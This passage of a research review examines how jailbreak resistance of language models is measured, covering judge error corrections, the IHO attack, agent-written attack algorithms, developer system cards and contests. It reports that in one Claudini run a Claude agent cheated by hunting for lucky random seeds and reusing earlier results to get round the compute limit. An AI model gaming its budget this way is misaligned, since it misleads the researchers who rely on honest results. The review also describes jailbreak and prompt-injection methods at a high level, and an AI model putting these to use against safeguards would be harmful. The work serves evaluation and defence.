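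A search that stops at its first flagged reply gives the weakest evidence, because it yields only one flagged reply for each behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several.

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If ten flagged replies are near-copies of one answer, the other nine add no evidence, and the chance that they include a real jailbreak stays at 22%. Precision can also vary between behaviours. Suppose it is 0.44 for half of them and zero for the rest, which averages 0.22. With ten flagged replies per behaviour, the formula gives a corrected ASR of 92%, but the true figure is about 50%, because the second half contains no real jailbreaks.

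Limbach and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that estimating p from a limited sample biases the corrected ASR slightly downwards, and that the correction ignores harmful replies the judge didn't flag. The corrected figure could therefore be too high or too low.

### Harm that judges miss

Missed harm matters most when a tester reports a low attack success rate as a sign that a model is safe. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes to a reply can raise a judge's rate of missed harm by as much as 0.24, even when the reply stays just as harmful. Gao surrounded harmful replies with harmless text and left the harmful part unchanged. The general-purpose judges changed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, but HarmBench's classifier did so in only 3.4%. When Gao then attacked the classifier using its gradients, it reversed its verdict on 21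 of 30 replies. Two annotators examined 80 of the reversed verdicts and found that all 80 replies were still harmful. A model that tends to wrap harmful answers in polite disclaimers could therefore look safer than it is, even if nobody intended it to.

The validation figures in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) show the same weakness in a carefully checked judge. A panel of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 replies, but it missed 23.6% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. People rechecked every reply on which the panel and the human labels disagreed. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to make a judge look better, because errors shared by the panel and the human labellers go unnoticed.

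With these error rates, the bias formula gives a score that is too high for models whose true rate of harmful replies is below 9% and too low for models above it. A model with a true rate of 1% would score 3%, and one with a true rate of 50% would score 39%.

The panel's miss rate varied by subject, from 11% for hacking to 33% for biology. FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak protects well against stray false alarms. But if the panel misses a third of harmful biology replies, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and would not count as universal. Replies to such a strong jailbreak may be more blatant than average and easier to catch, so the risk of missing one is probably smaller than this calculation suggests.

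### Replies that sound harmful but are useless

Some false successes are misreadings. In one of Davis and colleagues' examples, someone asked how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on hacked devices, the reply explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and a judge model counted this as a jailbreak. Limbach and colleagues found that Aegis counted empty replies as successes, and that two versions of Llama Guard gave high harm scores to the gibberish that a model with Circuit Breakers sometimes produces.

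A reply that tries to help with a crime but gets the facts wrong is harder to classify. Schwinn and colleagues counted such replies as harmful because they were judging whether the model was willing to comply, so their corrected success rates still include instructions that would not work. They cite earlier studies that found many supposed jailbreaks contain invented or useless instructions. They also cite one that found models sometimes give deliberately wrong answers that sound harmful enough to fool a judge.

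StrongREJECT's rubric can still give a wrong answer a high score, because it grades how specific and convincing a reply is. Testers can reasonably count wrong instructions as safety failures if they want to know whether safety training holds, but they need an expert to check the facts if they want to know how much a jailbreak would help a criminal. Expert checking matters most for weapons, where non-experts are least able to tell good instructions from bad ones.

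### Remedies and their limits

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the bias formula to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two models above, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 both give 0.5, the correct answer. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a human-labelled sample and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the method works only if the judge does better than guessing, which means the TPR must exceed the FPR.

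The correction is unstable when the judge is weak, because it divides any error in the measured rates by TPR − FPR. For a judge that is right 57% of the time on balanced data, about the average that Schwinn and colleagues report, TPR − FPR is only 0.14. An error of one percentage point in the measured ASR then becomes about seven points in the corrected ASR.

Estimating the judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another is also risky. If a tester applied model B's rates to model A, the corrected figure for A would be (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%, and two equally safe models would appear to be far apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which sharing error rates reversed a comparison between two models, with high apparent confidence. That case used biology exam questions, but the arithmetic is the same for jailbreaks. Reusing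 error rates is also risky within a search that optimises against a judge, because the final replies may be quite unlike the first ones. A tester should therefore label replies from the end of the search, separately for each model and attack.

Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging the scores of several judges did not bring them much closer to the human labels. On some behaviours the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Requiring most of a panel to agree, as Franco did with four judges out of five, should reduce false alarms but miss more real jailbreaks.

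Schwinn and colleagues also tried keeping only the 41 of 100 behaviours that were easiest to judge, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a figure caption. They picked those behaviours by how accurately the judges had rated them, so part of the improvement may be luck that would not carry over to new replies. A test made only of easy cases would also fail to measure subtler harms such as propaganda.

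Raising the score that counts as a success is simpler, and can greatly change the result. Against Circuit Breakers, the untrained attacker that Limbach and colleagues used had an ASR of 85% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 25% with a cut-off of 0.8. Both figures are hard to interpret without labels showing what the judge's scores correspond to.

Davis and colleagues reverse the judge's task. One model reads only the reply and writes the request that the reply would answer. A second model writes five similar requests as decoys, and a third checks whether the reconstructed request matches the original better than each decoy. If the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons, the reply counts as a jailbreak. The method almost never counts a refusal as a success, because a refusal contains nothing to reconstruct. The gap between judge models on the improved version of GCG shrank from 82 points to 12.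 However, the first model could not recover the request from about 40% of the replies that did fulfil a harmful request. Davis and colleagues warn against using the method alone to certify a model as safe, and say that a search might learn to exploit it too.

People still have to label some replies, and labelling the flagged ones takes much less work than labelling the rest. Suppose a search makes 512 attempts at each of 100 behaviours, and the judge marks nearly all of the 51,200 replies as safe. If someone labels a random 300 of the replies marked safe and finds none harmful, the share of harmful replies among them could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, or about 500 unnoticed jailbreaks.

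## Could one standard attack serve as a common test for all models?

Two laboratories can give the same model different scores because they use different judges and because each chooses and sets up its own attack. Researchers who test image classifiers also had the problem of differing attacks until 2020, when many adopted one standard attack.

### How image researchers got a common test

In these tests, the attacker may change every pixel of a picture slightly, typically by up to 8/255 of the pixel's full range (about 3%), to make the classifier mislabel the picture. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. A weak attack makes this figure too high, just as a weak jailbreak search makes a model's attack success rate (ASR) too low.

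Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explained why many attacks were weak. The usual attack changes the picture step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and it can get stuck if the person running it chooses a poor step size. It can also fail when the classifier is very confident, because the gradients of the error measure may be so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same number does not change its decisions, but for one published defence this alone made a nearly useless attack effective.

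Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, chooses its own step sizes, so users have nothing to tune, and it includes a measure of error that ignores the scale of the scores. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. Three use gradients, while Square Attack uses random search and only the classifier's outputs. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein wanted it to become "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

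*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and do not run an optimisation of their own before answering. Defences that break these rules tend to make standard attacks fail without being much more robust, so each needs a tailored attack.

The leaderboard also shows a warning when Square Attack succeeds on images that the gradient attacks missed, even though those attacks use more information about the model. This is a known sign that the gradient attacks are not working properly. It happened with a classifier whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

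AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but it overestimates the robustness of some defences. On RobustBench's table for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a classifier called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack adjusted to MeanSparse cut this to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks the classifier second. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes another defence that did well under AutoAttack but no longer looked highly robust under a tailored attack. The common test for image classifiers is therefore AutoAttack together with any tailored attack that lowers the score further.

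The test also relies on a convention about what attackers do. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's default setting alters pictures so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all the altered pictures. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

### Why text is harder

Changing pixels by 3% can't turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, so the correct label stays the same and the tester needs no judge to decide whether an attack worked. A jailbreak test has no such label, and the attacker can type anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a jailbreak-testing toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, notes that language models have no natural equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. Researchers therefore often compare attacks that used different numbers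 of queries or amounts of computation.

Commercial chatbots would also break RobustBench's entry rules. They choose their words partly at random, and a filter that replaces a reply with a stock refusal leaves a gradient search without a usable gradient. A jailbreak test can't leave such systems out, because they are the ones most people use. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems in language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones, and warns that another decade of work may bring little progress.

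Even the same attack can differ between laboratories. *AdversariaLLM* puts 12 attacks and 13 judges into two linked packages and corrects errors in how earlier tools prepared text for the model. With the same models, requests and algorithm, the corrections raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%. One error involved token sequences that typed text can never produce. GCG searches over tokens, and the model's software would divide the text of some sequences into different tokens. In 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, the toolbox's stricter check found impossible sequences that earlier checks had passed. Such differences may help explain why published GCG success rates against Llama 2 7B range from 2% to 54%.

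The toolbox also counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of collecting replies to it. GCG puts most of its effort into finding prompts and Best-of-N into collecting replies, so a single total would hide the difference. The toolbox so far covers only open-weight models and does not support defences added around a model.

### A candidate for the standard attack

Limbach and colleagues, also in Munich, designed Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) to do for language models what AutoAttack did for image classifiers. They set out six requirements for such an attack:

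- Access: it needs only the target's replies, since developers of the leading models keep the weights private.
- Adaptability: it uses the target's replies to adjust itself, including when filters surround the model.
- Transferability: it works on models and requests that played no part in the search.
- Efficiency: the total cost is low, counting any training, sampling and judging.
- Applicability: it takes little manual work to set up and few queries, since a developer may notice an attacker who sends many.
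- Harmfulness: it aims for seriously harmful replies, and gets better at finding them with more computation.

Limbach and colleagues scored IHO and four other attacks against this list, and IHO did well. They accept that the scores are partly a matter of interpretation. They gave Nasr and colleagues' attack the lowest mark for transferability because they had no access to it.

The June version of the IHO paper, *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need to Break LLMs* (2026), called the method "adaptive". The later version calls it "adapting" and keeps "adaptive" for attacks that people design by hand for one defence. By that definition IHO is a search rather than an adaptive attack, and its developers hope it is strong enough to make most hand-tailoring unnecessary.

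IHO's attacker is a language model that fills in blanks in a short text instead of writing from left to right. In each cycle, it writes many prompts for the training behaviours, the target replies, and StrongREJECT's judge scores the replies. IHO then pairs the prompts that drew the most harmful replies with those that drew the least harmful ones, and adjusts the attacker's weights to make the successful kind more likely in the next cycle. IHO needs no access to the target's internals, so it works the same way on a model with two filters as on a model with none.

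Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 JailbreakBench behaviours, six from each of the ten categories, and held out the other 40 for testing. Nearly all the attacks had 512 attempts per behaviour, and a reply counted as a success if the judge scored it above 0.8. These are the results on the training behaviours.

| Target model | GCG | Best earlier method | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 92% | 87% |
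| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| The same, with a filter | Not possible | 13% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

IHO did much better than the best earlier method on the defended models, but no better on the two models without an added defence. On the 40 held-out behaviours, IHO had the highest score against all six models, but its lead over the best earlier method was large only against the two versions with Circuit Breakers. Against the other four, it led by 7 to 9 points, or three or four behaviours. Limbach and colleagues think the held-out behaviours are slightly easier on average, since earlier methods also scored higher on them.

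The limit of 512 attempts does not count IHO's training. According to the settings in the paper's appendix, the attacker collected about 92,000 scored replies from each target before the test, or roughly 1,500 for each training behaviour. Best-of-N had only its 512 attempts. The comparison on held-out behaviours is fairer, because the attacker had not trained on them. A tester who reuses the trained attacker can also spread that training over many requests.

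### Circuit Breakers under four attacks

Results on Circuit Breakers depend heavily on the attack. GCG alone gives an ASR of 0%, the best earlier method (IHO's own attacker before training) gives 32%, and IHO gives 62%. Nasr and colleagues trained a more resource-intensive attacker against this defence, and it succeeded on every behaviour. Each figure measures an attack and a model together, and only the highest valid one is very informative about how weak the defence is.

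The last step, from 62% to 100%, may not reflect a stronger attack. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench's behaviours and a different judging method. When Limbach and colleagues lowered their own cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5, IHO's ASR against Circuit Breakers rose from 62% to 100%, while GCG's rose only from 0% to 7%. A common attack would be of limited use without a common judge and cut-off.

Limbach and colleagues suggest a score that needs no cut-off, the "expected volume under the surface", which averages the success rate over every possible cut-off and every number of attempts up to the limit. If four replies to one request all score 0.49, the ASR at a cut-off of 0.5 is zero, but the new score is 0.49. If one reply scores 0.51 and the other three score 0, the ASR is 100%, but the new score is 0.32. On Circuit Breakers, IHO scores 0.79, the untrained attacker 0.57 and GCG 0.12. The measure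 still depends on the judge being right, and their human check found that the judge was often wrong for this defence.

### Agents that write the attack

IHO keeps the algorithm fixed and trains the attacker. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents write new attack algorithms. An agent such as Claude Code starts with 33 published attacks, many of them based on GCG, and their results. It also gets a script that scores any new attack within a fixed amount of computation. The agent writes an algorithm, tests it, reads the result and tries again, about a hundred times.

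The researchers' main target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The agent's best algorithm got 32 of the 40 past the filter (80%), compared with 19 (47.5%) for the best published one. These figures measure how often the filter let a dangerous request through, not whether a chatbot would have answered it.

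With only 40 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90% for the new algorithm and 33% to 63% for the published one. The true gap may be smaller than these intervals suggest, because the researchers chose the new algorithm for its score on the same 40 requests. If a hundred algorithms each had a true success rate of 62% and their luck was independent, the best would score about 80% by luck. Luck probably added less here, because the algorithms resembled one another and faced the same requests. The published algorithm also benefited from selection, because its 47.5% was the best score among 33 attacks.

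A second, independent run reached 75%, and both runs got the loss that the algorithms minimise much lower than the published attacks did. The advantage therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the same algorithm, 75% in the main results and 40% in an appendix.

The researchers also tested the agents' algorithms on models that they were not developed on. Algorithms that the agents had developed on three other models succeeded in all 50 prompt injection tests against Meta-SecAlign 70B, compared with 82% for the best published attack after automatic tuning. But the researchers tested sequences of tokens, and they note that some of these may turn into different tokens when written out as text and tokenised again, which is the problem that *AdversariaLLM*'s check addresses. An attacker who can only send text might therefore do worse.

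Most of the improvement came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare and mainly helped when the search got stuck. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, compared with 0.12 when it started with the whole library. Agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude began searching for lucky random starting points and reusing earlier results to get round the limit on computation. This lowered the loss on the training request but did not help on the held-out ones, which is a good reason to hold some out.

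### Is this a sensible minimum?

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks written by agents, and that claims of robustness are not credible otherwise. This is a reasonable condition for taking a defence seriously, because the agent ran on a $200 subscription and five graphics cards, which many attackers could afford. Croce and Hein made nearly the same argument for AutoAttack.

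But AutoAttack is the same program for everyone, whereas an agent may write a different one each time. The two runs against OpenAI's filter produced very different algorithms. On a separate optimisation task, an agent based on Kimi K2.6 roughly matched Claude, while one based on GLM-5.1 did worse than ordinary tuning of the published attacks. A developer who used a weak agent could honestly report that a defence had passed. To compare defences, testers would have to agree on the agent, the number of rounds and the amount of computation, and update them as agents improve.

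The agents also had a narrower job than a human expert, who would read how a defence works and look for its particular flaw. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether agents can do that for image defences. The best attack rate was 75% on short, simplified versions of the defences, but the same agent reached only 13% on the original code. Those agents date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The result is still a reason to treat a defence's survival against an agent as weak evidence until someone has shown that the agent can break similar defences known to be flawed.

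A standard attack seems most useful as a filter for bad defences. If IHO or an agent's algorithm breaks a defence easily, nobody needs to pay an expert to examine it. If the defence survives, tailored attacks are worth the expense.

### Training against the test

The most obvious objection to any standard attack is that developers will train their models to resist it, as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red. A low score would then be little evidence that a model resists other attackers.

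But training on attacks isn't necessarily cheating. The best classifiers on RobustBench's original tables were all trained on altered images, yet AutoAttack's accuracy figures for them were within a tenth of a percentage point of those from the best tailored attack. Croce and colleagues dealt with the risk by inviting outsiders to submit stronger attacks and publishing the lowest accuracy anyone had found. *Claudini* similarly proposes that researchers use some benchmarks to develop new attacks, so that the test changes along with the defences.

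IHO has some protection against developers who train a model on the prompts from one of its attackers, because a tester can retrain the attacker against the new model and get different prompts. Limbach and colleagues did not test a model trained this way, so it is unclear how much protection the retraining provides.

### Closed models

*Claudini*'s algorithms need the target's gradients, which outsiders can't get for a closed model. IHO needs only the model's replies, and Limbach and colleagues tried it on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model that its developer serves with an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per behaviour, an attacker trained on GLM itself reached an attack success rate of 85%, and one trained on the open model Qwen2.5 32B reached 92.5%. The better of two earlier methods reached 27.5%. These figures come from the automated judge, but IHO's success rate remained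 high after it was corrected using human labels.

An attacker trained on one model does not always work on another. Attackers trained on weakly defended models did badly against strongly defended ones, and vice versa. Limbach and colleagues conclude that a single trained attacker can't replace retraining when two models differ greatly in robustness. A common test would therefore have to standardise the training procedure and allow the prompts to differ.

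Developers can also refuse to be tested. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for this kind of testing. The researchers left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons. A common test for all models would require developers to permit the testing, or to run the attack themselves and publish the results.

### Publishing the tools

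A public attack also helps people who want to misuse models. Limbach and colleagues argue that IHO adds little to the jailbreaks already available, that it will make academic testing much more reliable, and that the method is simple enough for others to rebuild. They plan to release the code and the trained attackers without restrictions, but not a collection of successful prompts or responses, which anyone could use without skill or computing power.

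Withholding the prompts seems a modest safeguard, since the released attackers are designed to write more. Running an attacker takes some skill and a graphics card, which will deter casual users more than organised criminals. The claim that IHO adds little is hard to reconcile with its results on GLM-5.3-Flash, where it succeeded more than three times as often as the earlier methods the researchers tried.

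*Claudini*'s case for publishing is stronger. Its attacks work only on models whose weights the attacker already has, and anyone with the weights can usually remove the safety training directly. *Claudini* also argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that keeping them secret mainly helps attackers who would have found them anyway. For a black-box attack like IHO, a testing body could keep the trained attackers private and publish only the method and the scores. But other researchers would then find it harder to check the scores, and making scores easy to check is one of the main reasons for having a common test.

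## How do AI developers and public institutes test jailbreak resistance now?

There is no common test, so each developer runs its own and publishes some of the results in a system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use automated search, but they differ in how many attempts they count and which defences they leave switched on.

### OpenAI's fixed and adaptive tests

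OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports both a fixed and an adaptive test. The fixed test uses difficult prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of these prompts that each model refuses. In the adaptive test, attackers send the model several messages and adjust their approach based on its answers. OpenAI ran both tests without its production filters, so the results describe the model alone.

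For the adaptive test, OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate". The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the rate is 1 − ASR(n). OpenAI plots this rate against n instead of giving a single figure. Astra did better than earlier models, although OpenAI had not trained it against these attackers.

The fixed test favours the newest model. OpenAI reported in its announcement of Astra that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI warns that older models are expected to score badly on the fixed prompts because attackers designed them to break older models. The cybersecurity figures probably come from those prompts, and if so, part of the gap reflects which models the attackers practised on. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replayed successful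 attacks.

OpenAI drew half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data, so Astra can't have done well on that half just by learning the patterns in that attacker's prompts.

OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. On its GPT-Red test of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% at the new one. The real figures are probably lower, since some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

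OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it ran an automated search that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about a month on 1,000 of them. That is a large search, but judging robustness from it would also require knowing what it found and whether it was still finding new jailbreaks at the end.

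### Anthropic's 200 attempts

Anthropic has reported how an attack's success rate grows with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 used attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in campaigns of 200 attempts. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* gives the results for prompt injection against Claude as a coding agent without extra safeguards. The last column of this table shows the success rate that would follow from the one-attempt rate if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

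| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Opus 4.5 with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, either setting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

The rate for Opus 4.5 rose 25-fold but stayed far below the rate expected if attempts were independent, probably because its weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios. A company using the agent would want to know which ones. The zeros for Opus 4.6 are impressive but don't show how it would do against a better attacker. Both models are now several generations old.

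Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The model behaved better with the safety instructions that Anthropic puts in the system prompt on its own website, so a business that uses the model without them may get a less cautious system than the website's users do.

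### Google's automated attackers

Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with prompt injections, because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and the models change quickly. Google has since tried to automate the design of the attacks too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports early positive results from using AlphaEvolve, a Google program that improves code by evolutionary search, to write better adaptive attacks. The paper is mainly about defence, though, and Google's most detailed attack results on Gemini 4 come from Kurakin and colleagues, who used teams of agents.

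Gemini 4 Argon looks much stronger in a lighter test. The security company Gray Swan found that prompt injections succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Kurakin and colleagues' agents, which had up to 320 queries, succeeded against the same model in 34% of their scenarios. The scenarios differed, so the difference in query budget can't explain the whole gap.

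### What government testers find

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has experts look for universal jailbreaks before companies release their models. The Decoder reported that the institute found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request it tried. The institute then tested GPT-5.6, which had been through OpenAI's 700,000 hours of automated search. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent, reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model could carry out long hacking tasks, and it seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill, whereas some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which limits the damage.

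OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added defences against them before release. That makes the released model safer than the one AISI broke, but it does not show how long it would take to find another universal jailbreak. Every round of testing had found one, so there are probably more.

The time experts need to jailbreak a model is a useful measure of its robustness. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models, even though every system tested was eventually broken. An attack success rate of 100% would have hidden this 42-fold increase. Davies also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and concluded that the gains came from engineering work on safeguards. Like other measures of effort, expert time depends on who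 is testing and with which tools.

US government testers have studied a related problem, which they call agent hijacking, where prompt injection makes an agent act for an attacker. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since been renamed, published AgentDojo tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, written for the tests, succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%, so here too a good share of the cases resisted repeated attempts. The model is old, but later academic studies also found that it is important to write new attacks and repeat them.

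### Independent testers and the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measured robustness by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that FAR.AI's basic search needed about $58 to find one for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search cost more than $14,200 and found none. A dollar figure is easier to understand than a success rate, and a low one gives a developer a clear reason to worry.

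The $14,200 figure applies only to this search, which combined publicly known techniques. A skilled team with its own idea might spend only a few days' wages. FAR.AI's results on the weaker models show how much skill matters. Against Grok, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided combinations produced 385. Against Gemini, the numbers were 18 and 231.

In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a newer model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

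| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The figures are for a single attempt, so they are closer to a static score than to a search score. iAfrica reports that these safeguards were weaker under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the items are sound.

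New static tests are still appearing. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, as JailbreakBench does. Because the jailbreak techniques are common, developers may already have trained their models against them.

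### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

An attack success rate usually gives every behaviour equal weight. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair objection to any count of jailbreaks, but a jailbreak that gets a model to answer three quarters of harmful requests about chemical weapons is serious.

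In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rater gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
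|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models already offer | Attacks about as capable as those of a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
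| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two "ease" scores measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline adds little capability, because criminals can already buy that service. A jailbreak that gets a model to find unknown software flaws could score 3 for capability gain. On a benchmark with one request of each kind, both jailbreaks would have the same attack success rate of 50%, because each would succeed on one of the two requests.

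The ease-of-discovery score is a rough version of Ehghaghi and colleagues' risk-compute curves, since both describe how much effort an attacker needs. A jailbreak rated 0 for ease of discovery would be rated 3 once somebody posted it online.

The baseline for capability gain also moves as tools improve. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, criminals can use that model, so a jailbreak of a competitor's well-protected model adds less to what they can already do. The competitor's jailbreaks could then get milder ratings even though its safeguards had not changed. This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of a model's robustness over time.

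The Forum calls version 1.0 a work in progress, advises against relying on it yet and has asked for comments by December 21. Version 1.0 resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July, when the company brought Claude Fable 5 back after an incident had made the model temporarily unavailable. Anthropic now uses severity in its own reports. Its statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is more informative than a success rate alone because it covers the most serious failures, though its value depends on how thoroughly people searched for them.

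### Contests and bounties

Contests bring in more people with different ideas than any laboratory can employ. The human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study had this advantage over the search program. Gray Swan runs the largest regular series of contests and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In its contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 anonymous models, and 157,308 of the messages (2.8%) broke a model's safeguards. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

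Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke anything. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If everyone had had the same 2.8% chance per message, almost nobody who sent that many would have failed every time. Some people no doubt gave up after a few tries, but the pattern suggests that skill is very unevenly spread. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the results of an ordinary user, who will probably fail, or an expert, who may succeed on the first day.

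Bounties reward people for finding particular kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic used one to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples that language models write from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. It first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, but that version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 fixed jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. In February 2025, it invited the public to attack the system. Within days, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

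The results of the fixed test and the contest are consistent. One reliable prompt among 10,000 would add only 0.01 percentage points to the success rate, but it would work for everyone who copied it.

### What laboratory tests leave out

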